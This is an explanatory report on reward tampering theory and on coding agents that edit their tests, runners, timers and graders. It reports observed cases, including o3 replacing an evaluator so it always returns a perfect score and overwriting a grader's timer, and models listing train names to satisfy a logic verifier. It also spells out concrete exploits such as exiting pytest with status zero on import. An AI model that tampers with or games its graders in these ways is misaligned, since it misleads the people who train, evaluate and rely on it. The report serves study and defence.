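# Reward tampering theory and coding agents that edit their tests and graders

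## Coding agents, their graders and causal diagrams

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project to complete a task, such as fixing a bug. Developers commonly train and evaluate these agents by running tests on the finished work and giving a high score when the tests pass. Some agents instead get a high score by changing the tests or the program that runs them. This is a case of reward tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Theorists were writing about reward tampering before language models could edit files. Much of their analysis uses the causal influence diagram, a graph that shows what an agent decides, what its decisions can affect and what its reward depends on.

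### Training on tests

A coding agent works in a sandbox, usually a container that holds the project's files and tools and keeps them separate from the rest of the machine. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. The model may read source files, search the project, run the tests, edit a function and run the tests again, until it marks the task as finished. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled from the model during training.

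Many of the tasks come from real software history. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a change accepted by a GitHub project and splits it into the code fix and the test changes. The pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix and puts it in a container with a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. To check the script, the pipeline requires it to return fail on the broken project and pass once the original fix is applied. This check does not cover cases where an agent has edited the tests.

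In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several rollouts of the same task, runs the grader on each, and adjusts the model to make rollouts that score higher than the rest of their group more likely. The grader is everything that turns the agent's work into a score: the tests, the test runner, the scoring script and the environment they run in. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists compilation, test coverage and the outcome of running the code among the things such programs check. Some systems add a learned judge, but the one described in *CodeMidas* (2026) takes its reward only from executed tests.

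Even a small experiment of this kind produces more rollouts than anyone will read. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 256 rollouts per step for 160 steps, or 40,960 in total. A plain test-based reward doesn't reflect how the agent got the tests to pass because, as the Qwen Team points out, it depends only on the state in which the agent leaves the project.

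### Why the agent can reach its grader

Software projects keep their tests next to their code. Lu and colleagues list what else a typical project keeps beside its editable source files: the prepared data that tests load, configuration plugins, the routines that decide whether two values count as equal, and hooks that run during evaluation. An agent needs to run the tests to find its mistakes, and many legitimate changes to a program also require changes to its tests, so a developer who locks all these files also blocks some legitimate work.

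Locking the test file may not be enough either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes a minimal reward program for code. It writes the candidate solution and the tests into one temporary directory and runs the testing tool pytest there. It returns 1 if pytest exits with status zero, and 0 if pytest exits with any other status or takes longer than three seconds. Because the solution runs in the same process as the tests, a solution file that ends the process with status zero on import would earn the full reward before any test had run. A comment in the listing says that it is a teaching skeleton and that a production system needs a hardened sandbox. The detector that Lu and colleagues built checks for this kind of abrupt exit.

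Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Their example of such an environment is the real world. A container with a writable test directory meets the same condition on a much smaller scale.

Suppose a coding agent is given a project with one broken function, which parses dates. The function fails three of the ten tests in the project's test file, the three in which the day comes before the month. The agent can write to this file. The reward is 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise, so the project initially scores 0 and would still score 0 if the agent fixed only two of the three failures.

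The agent earns a reward of 1 if it repairs the function, and also if it rewrites the three failing tests to expect the wrong dates the function returns. This is the observed reward, the score used in training. The intended reward, the score the designers would give if they could judge the task perfectly, is 1 for the repair and 0 for the rewritten tests.

The agent could also leave the test file alone and add a few lines to the function to recognise the three failing inputs and return the expected answers. The function still cannot read a date with the day first, but the agent has not interfered with anything that scores it. This is gaming, which means getting unintended reward from a flawed reward function without changing the reward function or its inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, so remedies for tampering need not prevent it.

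### Wireheading and the delusion box

The idea of an agent that seizes its own reward goes back to rat experiments that began with a misplaced electrode. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats will work for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir, reprints Olds's account of one rat that had gone 24 hours without food. The experimenters put mash at the end of both arms of a T-shaped platform and stimulated the rat's brain halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without reaching the food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts later studies in which rats chose self-stimulation over food until they starved. But in its own experiment, rats stimulated continuously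 for up to six weeks lost weight only at first. The novelist Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in 1969 for people with such an implant, and AI researchers adopted "wireheading" for systems that hack their own reward channel.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent sends it, so the agent can replace its observations with ones it chooses. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can use the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If the agent believes with probability p that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r if it leaves the box alone, then using the box is worth more than p and leaving it alone is worth less than pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r),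 if not sooner. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau applied the same argument to other idealised agents. An agent that pursues a fixed goal defined on its observations uses the box, and so does one whose utility comes from predicting its observations correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment mostly avoids the box, because inputs it creates itself teach it nothing about the world outside. These results depend on what each agent maximises. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues built on this in work first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. They used causal influence diagrams to work out which objectives leave an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

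### How to read a causal influence diagram

Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to work out what a machine learning system has an incentive to do, given its objective and environment.

In these diagrams, a square is a decision node, something the agent chooses. A diamond is a utility node, a quantity the agent maximises. For a coding agent in training, this is the observed reward. A circle is a chance node, which covers everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node it comes from can causally affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows may never form a loop, so a file that changes during a task needs a separate node for each point in time.

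Each chance or utility node X in the graph has a probability distribution P(X | parents of X), where the parents are the nodes with arrows into X. The agent supplies the distribution for a decision node. This distribution is called the agent's policy, and it can depend only on the nodes with information links into that decision node. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of the utility nodes.

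For the date-parsing task, let the decision A be all the edits the agent makes in one rollout. C is the code as the agent leaves it, T is the test file as the agent leaves it, and R is the reward, which is 1 if C passes all ten tests in T. One more chance node, S, stands for the project as the agent found it. A dotted arrow runs from S to A, because the agent can read the project before it edits anything. Solid arrows run from S to C and to T, because lines that the agent does not touch stay as they were. That leaves two routes from the decision to the reward:

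- A → C → R, through the code
- A → T → R, through the tests

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an informal companion to the theory by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, shows the same diagram for a toy game. The route the designers want is in green, and the route through the reward function is in red.

An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. The agent can change only nodes downstream of its decision, and a change can raise the reward only if it happens upstream of the reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node. This is the path rule. In the date-parsing diagram, C and T lie on such a path, but S does not. The agent would have scored better if it had found a working function, but it cannot change what it found.

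The rule works on nodes, so it can't distinguish between actions that follow the same path through the graph. Hard-coding answers for the three failing inputs follows the path A → C → R, just as a proper repair does.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove a formal version for diagrams with a single decision. They say an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if giving X the value it would have had under some other decision d, with everything else happening as before, would change the expected utility of every optimal policy. Suppose that in the date-parsing task the agent can get tests to pass only by editing them. Every optimal policy then edits them and earns a reward of 1. If the test file were as it would have been had the agent done nothing, the reward would drop to 0, so the agent has an incentive on T. The theorem states that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if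 a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical criterion applies to intention. If no path runs from the decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, "intentionally or otherwise".

Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. Suppose the agent adds print statements that write to a scratch log, reads the log, and then edits the function. If the log has no other route to the reward, then as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else, in this case the cause of the bug. That kind of influence is usually harmless and often what a designer wants.

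### What a diagram can establish

The theorem's "if and only if" is about whether a diagram admits an incentive, which means that some set of probabilities that fits the graph would produce one. The actual probabilities may not. An arrow from T to R says that the reward can depend on the test file. If the test runner loads its tests from another directory, R does not depend on T and the agent gains nothing by editing the file. It also gains nothing if the project's function already passes all ten tests. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent.

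The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, a limit that Everitt, Carey and colleagues state themselves. The Qwen Team reports that an automated review of one model's rollouts on training tasks flagged tampering with tests in 3.69% of them and tampering with the surrounding evaluation machinery in 8.25%. The model passed the grader in 59.99% of all rollouts, compared with 47.29% of those flagged for tampering with tests and 41.47% of those flagged for tampering with the evaluation machinery. A path to the reward clearly did not make the reward easy to get. These figures don't establish that tampering lowers the score, however, since an agent may well tamper on tasks where it is already failing.

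The method is strong at showing that an incentive is absent. If no directed path runs from A through T to R, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the tests, however capable it is. A designer can break the path at either end. Making the test file read-only removes the arrow from A to T, while changing what the reward depends on can remove the arrow from T to R. Everitt, Carey and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a recommender system that earns reward for clicks, which gives it an incentive to shift its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, so that shifting opinions no longer affects the reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter also prefer to change what the reward depends on. They do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward function to hold indefinitely against more capable agents.

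Either way, the guarantee depends on the graph being correct. Leaving out the arrow from A to T means claiming that no sequence of commands available to the agent changes the test file, and someone has to check that claim against the permissions, the runner and everything else in the container. Engineers build the container, so they know far more about its causal structure than a modeller knows about a social media user's opinions, but they can still miss things. Lu and colleagues argue that hardening an environment before training tests it only against the initial model and misses leaks that surface after tens of updates.

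## The formal model of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues build their model on the Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning. At each time step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent chooses an action Aₜ. The next state depends only on Sₜ and Aₜ. The agent receives a reward Rₜ, which depends on the state. A standard agent acts to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. The state can describe as little as the position of the dirt in a room or as much as everything in the universe.

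People who use this model usually assume that an agent with the highest possible reward has completed the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop that assumption. They use one reward function for what the designers want and another for the reward the program actually gives the agent, and they let the second one change.

### A reward function that can change

The reward takes the form R(Sₜ; Θ). R is a fixed formula, and Θ is a set of parameters that determines how much the formula pays in each state. The model has two versions of Θ:

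- Θₜ, the implemented parameter, is whatever the reward program uses at time t. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ).
- Θ∗, the intended parameter, is the one that rewards the intended task. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗).

Both formulas evaluate the same state, so the two rewards can differ only when Θₜ differs from Θ∗. The intended parameter Θ∗ has no time index because what the designers want does not change over time.

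The probability distribution P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ) describes how the implemented parameter changes between steps. It depends on Θₜ because the program normally stays the same, and on Θ∗ because any corrections the user makes reflect what they want. It depends on the state and the action because the agent may be able to rewrite the program, or to help or hinder the user's corrections. The distribution covers both the user's updates and the agent's edits, and does not distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

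As in the date-parsing task, the causal influence diagram has two routes from the first action to the next reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, through the state of the world
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, through the reward function

Designers want the agent to use the first route, changing the state of the world, because users benefit from the state and rarely from the reward parameter itself. A single edit to the parameter can raise the reward at every later step, because later parameters depend on earlier ones, as Θ₃ does on Θ₂.

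Θ₁ is already in place when the agent first acts, so changing it cannot be an instrumental goal, even if the agent would score better with a different Θ₁. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted cases like this as incentives, because it defined an agent's incentive to intervene on a variable by whether the agent could do better if it were free to set that variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this definition includes events the agent cannot bring about, and so overstates what shapes its behaviour.

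### Intended conditions

A user who sets up a reward function assumes, often without writing it down, that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent leaves the reward program's source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. While these conditions hold, the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call them the intended-RF conditions, where RF stands for reward function, and represent them as a set of allowed state-action pairs. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences that function by causing one of the conditions to fail.

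Their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld is a small example. The agent moves around a grid that holds one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and it pushes an object by walking into it. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the observed reward is:

Rₜ = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and the two together make up Θₜ. Each also has a tile on the grid, and its sign flips when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter becomes −1, which are the intended values. The episode begins with these values reversed, so at first the program gives positive reward for rocks and negative reward for diamonds. The agent is meant not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

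The table shows what the agent earns per step once it has finished moving things. The figures follow from the formula.

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then collects the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
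| Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent maximises the observed reward, so its best plan is the one in the last row. This plan requires only one visit to the diamond tile, because the rock parameter is already +1 at the start.

The detour takes time, so tampering yields more total reward only if the episode is long enough. Suppose an agent that meets the conditions has the diamond in place after 10 steps, and a tampering agent needs 30 steps to bring in all three objects. Even if the tampering agent earns nothing along the way, both have collected a reward of 30 by step 40, and after that the tampering agent earns two more per step than the other.

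The second and third rows break the conditions in different ways. When the agent flips a parameter tile, it changes the reward program itself, which is a form of wireheading. Similarly, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. When the agent avoids the user, it interferes with updates to the reward program, which is called feedback tampering. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that always gives the maximum reward.

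### Why the conditions are part of the definition

The intended conditions are needed to identify tampering, because a change to Θₜ is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the gridworld, an agent that visits the user changes both parameters and does exactly what the designers want, while an agent that avoids the user tampers by keeping both parameters from changing.

For the same reason, reward function tampering cannot be defined within an ordinary Markov decision process. A modeller could describe the gridworld as one by treating the two parameter tiles as part of the state. The reward would be a fixed function that gives 3 per step whenever both tiles show +1 and all the objects are in the goal area. In that description, the agent that flips the tile has found the best policy. To call it tampering, the modeller has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function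 and which behaviour the designers were counting on.

DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, includes a variant of the game with three rocks, no user tile and a reward that starts out correct. In the code, the two switches are characters on the board, like the walls and the rocks, and the agent toggles them by walking over them. The program also keeps a score hidden from the agent, which adds 1 for each diamond in the goal area and subtracts 1 for each rock, whatever the switches show. With both switches at +1 and all four objects in the goal area, the agent would receive 4 per step while the hidden score fell by 2. The hidden score shows that something has gone wrong but not whether the agent tampered, because an agent that exploited a badly written but untouched reward function would also lose points. A reader can identify the tampering only from the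 comments in the file, which explain that the switches represent the agent's reward function.

Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the arrows in the influence diagram have to match how the environment works. Everitt, Carey and colleagues compare pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, and in each pair only one diagram gets the incentives right. The modeller therefore can't pick the right diagram from logs of the agent's actions and rewards alone, and has to know how the environment produces them.

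### Claim 1

Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function". The word "may" allows for exceptions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that the agent has nothing to gain from tampering if the implemented function already gives the maximum reward in every state. Another exception would be an episode that ends before the agent can reach any tile.

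One example is enough to support a claim of this kind, and the gridworld provides it. The example matters because an episode contains many decisions, while the path theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers only diagrams with one. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that one decision can represent the choice of a whole policy, and that earlier work converts some problems with several decisions into single-decision problems by fixing the policies for the later decisions. The gridworld example needs neither method, because its rewards can be added up directly.

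Everitt, Kumar and Hutter also found some experimental support by training agents in another version of the game, in which the agent changes the rules by pushing words around the grid. The standard agent quickly learned to tamper. It collected more reward than the redesigned agent they compared it with, but did much worse at gathering diamonds. The environment was very small, with a short route to the reward function, so we can't infer from this result how often tampering would arise in a larger one.

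Claim 1 also doesn't specify what kind of agent would act on such a goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think that only sufficiently capable systems will use these opportunities, but they don't assume that doing so requires advanced causal reasoning. An agent might learn that a certain sequence of moves yields high reward without knowing that it has changed its reward function.

### Tampering with the inputs

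So far the reward function has had direct access to the state. Real reward functions usually work from sensors or some other record, and an agent can falsify the record while leaving the function alone. To model this, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues place an observation between the state and the reward:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Here Sₜ contains the features of the world that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are. Θᴼₜ describes how those features appear in the observation. The reward function now receives observations instead of states, and it may use the whole history of observations and actions. For simplicity, the agent and the reward function receive the same observations.

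Some variation in Θᴼₜ is harmless. If an agent with a camera turns its head, the relationship between the world and the picture changes, as the designers expect. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θᴼₜ outside its intended range. This range plays the same role as the intended conditions for the reward function, and it too has to come from the designers.

The relationship has to be between the observation and the features relevant to the task, not the complete state of the world. Suppose the agent tapes a photograph of a diamond to its camera. The camera still shows exactly what is in front of it, so its relationship to the complete state is the same, but its relationship to the diamonds has changed. The paper suggests a loose test, which is to ask how the observation would differ if someone had changed the relevant feature a moment earlier. Moving a diamond would change the picture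 if the diamond were in plain view, but not if the photograph covered the lens.

A second gridworld turns this into a game with one diamond and one rock. The agent can see only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the most recent view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view on each visit, and another adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and an attempt to add a fifth removes them all.

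If the agent pushes the real diamond into the goal area, it earns a reward of 1 per step. If it visits the fake-diamond tile four times and then goes to the goal area, it sees four diamonds there and earns 4 per step without having moved the real one. The reward function works as written in both cases.

The path to the reward in this case is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. Claim 6 is therefore that a standard agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its RF-inputs". This goal might be weak if the agent shares its observations with the reward function, because falsifying them also deprives the agent of information it may need to earn its next reward. Ring and Orseau had noted this about the delusion box. If the reward function has separate inputs, the agent can falsify those and still observe accurately, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger.

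The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easily anyone can examine the function at risk. An implemented reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so a designer, or the agent itself, can run it on any input and see what reward it returns. The observation function takes a state of the world as its input, and nobody can put the world into an arbitrary state to test it. Remedies that query a stored copy of the reward function therefore don't directly apply to tampering with its inputs.

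### Where gaming fits

The gridworlds also help show what the model leaves out. If the first gridworld had no user or parameter tiles, the program would pay +1 for rocks for the whole episode. An agent that pushed in both rocks would earn 2 per step and do the opposite of what the designers wanted. This would be gaming, because the agent would not have influenced the reward function or its inputs. In the original gridworld, an agent that walks around the user and pushes in the same two rocks has tampered. The final positions of the rocks and the reward are the same in both cases, but only the second agent prevented a correction that the designers were relying on.

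Everitt, Hutter and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the boundary between gaming and reward tampering. They exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as a variety of gaming in which the agent exploits the implemented reward function through false input. These statements are compatible only if "gaming" has two senses. The broad sense covers any exploitation of a reward function that the agent has not altered, while the narrow sense also requires the function's inputs to be genuine. The exclusion applies to the narrow sense, which this report uses.

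Papers differ on whether influencing users counts as reward tampering. The 2021 paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions to get more likes. It would count this as tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, treats the same kind of influence as a form of reward misspecification, because the person ends up giving positive feedback for things that do not benefit them. The causal analysis is the same under either label, since in both accounts the user lies on a path from the system's behaviour to its reward.

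### What the model assumes

In the model, time passes in discrete steps, and the agent acts and observes through well-defined channels. The paper argues that using discrete time should make little difference if the steps are fine enough. Well-defined channels are a stronger assumption for a program running on a computer than for an agent in a grid, because the boundary between the program and its environment may be less clear.

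The model concerns online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns while it acts in the environment that computes its rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over in some form to offline training, where data collection and learning happen in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work. They assume a single fixed task, so the model does not cover users whose wishes change over time. They also do not study side effects or goals that arise from something other than the reward.

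The analysis also assumes that the agent optimises the objective its designers give it. The paper sets aside the possibility that a trained model pursues something else. Its claims are about what an objective gives an agent an incentive to do, so they cannot by themselves predict what a particular trained model will do.

The last limit matters most to anyone who hopes to use the theory as a complete safety measure. Even if a design removes every reason to tamper, the designers must still write a good reward function. If Θ₁ mistakenly rewards collecting rocks and nobody ever corrects it, an agent with no interest in tampering will collect rocks.

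### The argument against relying on isolation

One obvious defence is to put the reward function where the agent can't reach it, which in the model means removing the arrow from the action to Θ₂. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues have doubts about isolation because real tasks are complex. They argue that any non-trivial real-world task needs a complicated mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may be able to influence this mechanism inappropriately. Designers can isolate or encrypt the mechanism, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

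This is an unproven prediction. Isolation could still work well against a given agent, and the paper does not estimate how capable an agent would have to be before isolation failed. The argument is strongest when the agent still has a motive to tamper, because it then has reason to look for any route to the reward function that the designers missed, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

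Ward and colleagues describe a similar problem with human feedback. One proposal gives the human a helper system that points out errors and warns of attempts at manipulation. This may make the human harder to fool, but the learning agent still gets better feedback if it fools them. It therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the human, and now has a reason to deceive the helper too.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore look for objectives under which an agent able to change its reward function would gain nothing by doing so. They claim that these designs prevent tampering however capable the agent becomes. Most of the designs follow one of two approaches. Some judge future outcomes using the current version of a variable, as current-reward-function objectives do. Others make the reward depend on a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the intended reward function itself,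 which the agent has to infer from evidence. Both approaches rely on assumptions, and some designs leave the agent with other instrumental goals, such as preserving its present reward function or seeking more information about the intended one.

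## Where tests and grading scripts fit in the model

In the gridworlds, the reward function was a pair of tiles on the floor. A coding environment is a directory of files and some running programs, and the modeller has to decide which of these belong to the state, which to the implemented reward function, and which to the information that function receives. These choices determine which remedies can apply.

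### Assigning the variables

In the date-parsing task, the runner executes the project's code on some inputs and captures the output. The tests compare this output with the expected dates, the runner reports which tests passed, and the scoring script turns the report into a 1 or a 0:

code → captured output → test outcomes → report → score

The source code is part of the state, Sₜ. It must be, because the designers want the code improved, and the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ∗) can depend on the agent's work only through the state. The state also includes unmeasured facts about the code, such as how fast it actually runs.

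The visible tests and their expected outputs belong to the implemented parameter, Θₜ. Rewriting the three failing tests raises the observed reward while the code stays the same, so the increase must come from a change in Θₜ. If the modeller put the test file in the state instead, rewriting the tests would no longer count as tampering, just as with the gridworld's parameter tiles. So if the designers treat the test file as part of how they score the work, the modeller must include it in Θₜ.

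Test-runner configuration also belongs to Θₜ. It controls which tests the runner collects, how long each may take and whether failed tests are retried, so editing it can change the score of unchanged code. The scoring script belongs to Θₜ for the same reason. One can read the fixed formula R as the instruction "run the grader on this project" and Θₜ as the contents of the grader.

Timers are different, because they supply a measurement for the grader to judge. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, uses this reward:

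r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

Here C is 1 if the program passes the final correctness checks and 0 otherwise, T is its measured running time, and B is the running time of the original program. Suppose B is 100 seconds and the agent's correct program really takes 80. The reward should be 0.2. If the agent makes the clock report 1 second, the reward is 0.99, although the formula and the program are the same. The agent has changed the observation parameter Θᴼₜ, which is the relationship between the true running time and the recorded one. A log's contents are also part of the observation Oₜ, and Θᴼₜ determines whether they match what happened.

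A coding agent often has its own view of the project through the terminal, while the grader reads separate files. The theory predicts a stronger incentive for input tampering in this case.

Hidden tests also belong to Θₜ, but the agent cannot read them and should not be able to change them. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that makes cheating on programming problems easy, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They did not tell the agents about these cases and wrote them to a file only after the agent had finished. This protects the contents of the hidden tests but not necessarily the way they run. If the test runner loads configuration from the project, the agent can still influence the result. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this flaw in the benchmark SWE-bench during an audit.

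The model does not specify whether the runner is part of the reward function. If it is, the report it passes to the scoring script is an internal step. If only the scoring script counts as the reward function, the runner is a sensor and its report is an input. Here, the parts that judge the program, including the runner, belong to Θₜ, while timers, logs and saved results belong to Θᴼₜ. Either classification works if the designer protects both the reward function and the sources of its inputs, because an untouched scoring script will still return a false score if it reads a report from an altered runner.

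### Six behaviours

The table applies these assignments to six things coding agents do. Replacing something in memory has two rows because a timer and a scoring function are assigned to different variables.

| Behaviour | What changes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening an assertion in a test | Θₜ | Reward function tampering |
| Changing how the runner reports results | Θₜ | Reward function tampering (input tampering if the runner counts as a sensor) |
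| Replacing the scoring function in memory | Θₜ | Reward function tampering |
| Replacing a timer in memory | Θᴼₜ | Input tampering |
| Writing a false result file | Θᴼₜ | Input tampering |
| Special-casing the visible test inputs | Sₜ only | Gaming |
| Copying the fix from the repository's history | Sₜ only | None of these |

The tampering labels assume that the designers did not permit the change.

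The in-memory cases come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's model o3 replacing an evaluator with a version that always returned a perfect score. On a task that asked for a fast program for a graphics processor, the agents' hacks included overwriting the grader's timer. Such changes can leave every file in the project unchanged, so an audit that looks only for edited test files would miss them. One of the two detectors in Gomez (2026), *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, has this limitation.

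One submission can also fall into two categories. In one of METR's examples, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it as its own. It also switched off the synchronisation that the grader needed to measure the real running time. Returning the grader's answer is gaming, because the program left both that answer and the comparison intact, but disabling the synchronisation is input tampering.

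The closest observed behaviour to writing a false result file is fabrication, which *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists among the few types of hack its research agents produced in preliminary experiments. How fabrication is classified depends on what the agent fabricates. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and one of its messages read "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". If such an agent skips the training and writes a false log of it, it has tampered with an input. If it instead submits an untrained model that an untouched check accepts, it has gamed the check.

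Copying a fix is harder to classify, because it may leave the project as the designers wanted it. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model that obtained roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the commit history. If the intended reward depends only on the finished code, a correct copied fix earns an intended reward of 1, the same as the observed reward. Copying would not be reward tampering even if the agent were forbidden to read the history, because reading the history does not influence the reward function.

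The designers may still have good reason to object if they want to train or measure the agent's ability to find a bug, since copying a fix shows very little of that ability. To express this in the model, they have to make the intended reward depend on how the agent reached its answer. A grader that checks only the finished project is then a flawed reward function, and copying the fix counts as gaming.

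### Gaming an untouched verifier

The clearest evidence of gaming without tampering comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound. The models had to return a short logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer assigned the right label to each train in the puzzle.

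Some models returned a list instead of a rule, stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 also produced a version that looked like a rule but defined eastbound trains as those containing one of several cars it identified by name. Both kinds of answer satisfy the verifier without explaining what makes a train eastbound. The models affected the reward only through their answers and did not alter the verifier, the descriptions or the labels.

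To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept all their properties, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names does not. They found shortcuts in GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not. They counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest.

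These model families differ in much more than their training method, so we can't conclude from the comparison that the training caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, the rewards on the original and renamed puzzles diverged midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With a verifier that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one family of logic puzzles, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing happens in software projects.

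A remedy for tampering would not have prevented the shortcuts. An agent with a current-reward-function objective would have just as much reason to list the trains, because the initial verifier already gives full reward for the list. Improving the reward function did prevent the shortcuts. Hidden tests can do the same in the date-parsing task, since a function that recognises three particular dates will fail on others.

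But hidden tests also have gaps. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a heuristic that did not solve the general problem. They attribute this to a poor spread of test cases. They treat heuristics separately from hard-coded answers, because a heuristic may be the agent's honest best effort. The formal model does not make this distinction. Heuristics and hard-coded answers both change only the code, and both count as gaming when they earn more than the intended reward.

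### What the intended conditions settle

For the date-parsing task, the designers might allow the agent to read and run the tests and add new ones, but not to change what the existing tests accept, how the runner works, or the records that the grader reads. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that requires similar conditions in writing. For each benchmark task, a configuration lists the resources, the permissions and the points at which the agent's work passes to the grader. The system then checks evidence from a run against these boundaries.

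Written conditions settle most questions about new tests. If a user asks an agent to write tests, the test file is the product and is part of the state. The designers then need another way to score it, perhaps by checking whether the new tests catch known bugs. If they instead run the agent's tests and reward it when they pass, the agent can earn full reward with a test that checks nothing. This is gaming, because the designers asked the agent to write the tests and it broke no condition by doing so.

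An agent fixing a bug may write its own scratch test to reproduce it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, allows for this in its rules for detecting reward hacking. The rules ignore skip markers in these scratch tests. A new test that could never fail counts as misleading reporting, but is not enough by itself for a verdict of hacking.

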